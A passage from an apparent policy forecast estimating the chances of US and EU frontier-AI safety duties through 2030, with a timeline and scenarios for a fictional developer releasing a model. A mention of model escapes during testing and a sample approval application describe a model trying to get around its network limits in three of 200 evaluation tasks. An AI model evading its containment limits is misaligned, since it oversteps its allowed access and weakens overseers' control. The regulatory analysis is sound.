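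1 − (0.92 × 0.87) = 20 per cent

If reporting test results were enough, the chance would be closer to 35 per cent. A president has more reason to issue such an order if Congress has not acted. If the 20 per cent chance also holds without a statute, developers have about a 60 per cent chance of facing either kind of federal duty by 2030 (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20).

### Whether the EU duty survives

The best evidence that the EU will keep its risk-assessment duty is that it has just amended the AI Act to reduce burdens on business and did not change Article 55. The higher compute threshold that France and Germany want would not end the duty. The main developers already comply with the Code of Practice or say they do, so repeal would save them less than it would have in 2025.

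The risk is that the EU can change course quickly. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it was in force eight months later. Another simplification package could follow from the "digital fitness check", a review of the EU's digital laws that the Commission began when it proposed the Omnibus. The US government also objects to European rules on American technology companies and could use trade talks to demand changes to them.

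The first enforcement decision could make new duties more or less likely. A finding that the AI Act does not cover escapes during testing might lead legislators to close the gap, while a large fine might strengthen those who want weaker rules. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. If it opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter and they take as long, decisions would come around the end of 2028.

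| Date | Event | How it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | The new US Congress begins | Sponsors must reintroduce their bills |
| July 2027 | First review of the EU Code of Practice due | Could change the assessment procedure |
| 2 August 2027 | EU deadline for models released before August 2025 | More models need assessments |
| 2 December 2027 | EU high-risk duties begin for listed uses | Late standards could bring calls for another delay |
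| December 2027 and 2028 | Usual time for the US defence bill | Could carry a federal duty |
| 2 August 2028 | EU high-risk duties begin for regulated products; Commission evaluation of parts of the Act due | Could lead to amendments |
| 7 November 2028 | US elections | Decide who controls the second window |
| About the end of 2028 | Possible first decisions on OpenAI and Anthropic | Could settle how far the Act covers research |
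| 20 January 2029 | A new US president takes office | Can revoke or issue executive orders |
| June 2029 | European Parliament elections | A new majority and then a new Commission |
| 2 August 2029 | Commission's general review of the Act due | Could propose wider changes |

The EU duty has about a 95 per cent chance of still being in force on 1 January 2030. There is perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the EU repeals it or makes it voluntary by then, about a 2 per cent chance that it is suspended on that date, and a less than 1 per cent chance that a court rules against it. A higher compute threshold is much more likely than any of these. A company whose only large model fell below the new threshold would no longer have the duty, even though the law would remain in force.

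### Three pictures of 2029

A law that Congress passes in 2029 would bind almost no one before 2030. So even if Congress is as likely as not to pass a statute by the end of that year, federal arrangements will most likely still be voluntary for most of 2029, with a probability of about 74 per cent. There is perhaps a 20 per cent chance that a federal audit law will be in place instead and a 6 per cent chance that federal law will require approval before release, though the duties under either could start later.

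Suppose Fellside, the fictional developer from earlier examples, wants to release Tarn 3 to selected partners on 1 September 2029 and to everyone on 1 October. In all three scenarios, Fellside sells the model in the EU, so it notifies the Commission and sends the AI Office its framework and a model report, as it did for the first Tarn.

**If the voluntary arrangements persist**, Fellside does not have to file anything with the federal government. If the new president has kept the June 2026 framework, Fellside can offer officials access to Tarn 3 from 2 August, 30 days before the partners get it. If the company has joined the White House accord, an auditor reports to its board. State law requires Fellside to publish its safety framework and, by Tarn 3's release, a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send summaries of its internal-use assessments to California and New York every three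 months, keep its ownership statement in New York up to date, and publish a redacted copy of its Illinois audit.

**Under a federal audit law**, Fellside also files in Washington. Suppose Congress had passed a law like the July FRONTIER Act in December 2027, with the same start dates. Since December 2028, Fellside has had to register with the new regulator, publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, hire an auditor every year and send in summaries of its internal-use assessments. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The duty to hire a licensed verifier starts a year after the regulator grants the first licence. If the regulator granted it in March 2029, nobody would have to judge whether Fellside's protections were adequate until March 2030. Fellside can release Tarn 3 on 1 October without waiting for a reply. It may still have to file with the states, depending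 on whether the federal law preempts theirs.

**If the law requires approval before release**, Fellside needs an answer as well as a filing. With an 18-month delay like the one in the SAFE AI draft, the president would have had to sign the law by 1 April 2028 for it to cover the general release. Fellside would submit its own risk assessment, an outside evaluator's report and its planned safeguards, perhaps in June to leave time for questions. The application might begin like this:

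> We request approval to release Tarn 3 on 1 October 2029. The evaluator found that the model tried to get around its network limits in three of 200 tasks. We have since blocked the route it used, and the evaluator's repeat test found no further attempts. We ask to give 20 partners access from 1 September.

If the law also covered limited releases, the partners would have to wait for approval too. Fellside could not sell Tarn 3 on 1 October if the regulator was still reading the evaluator's report.
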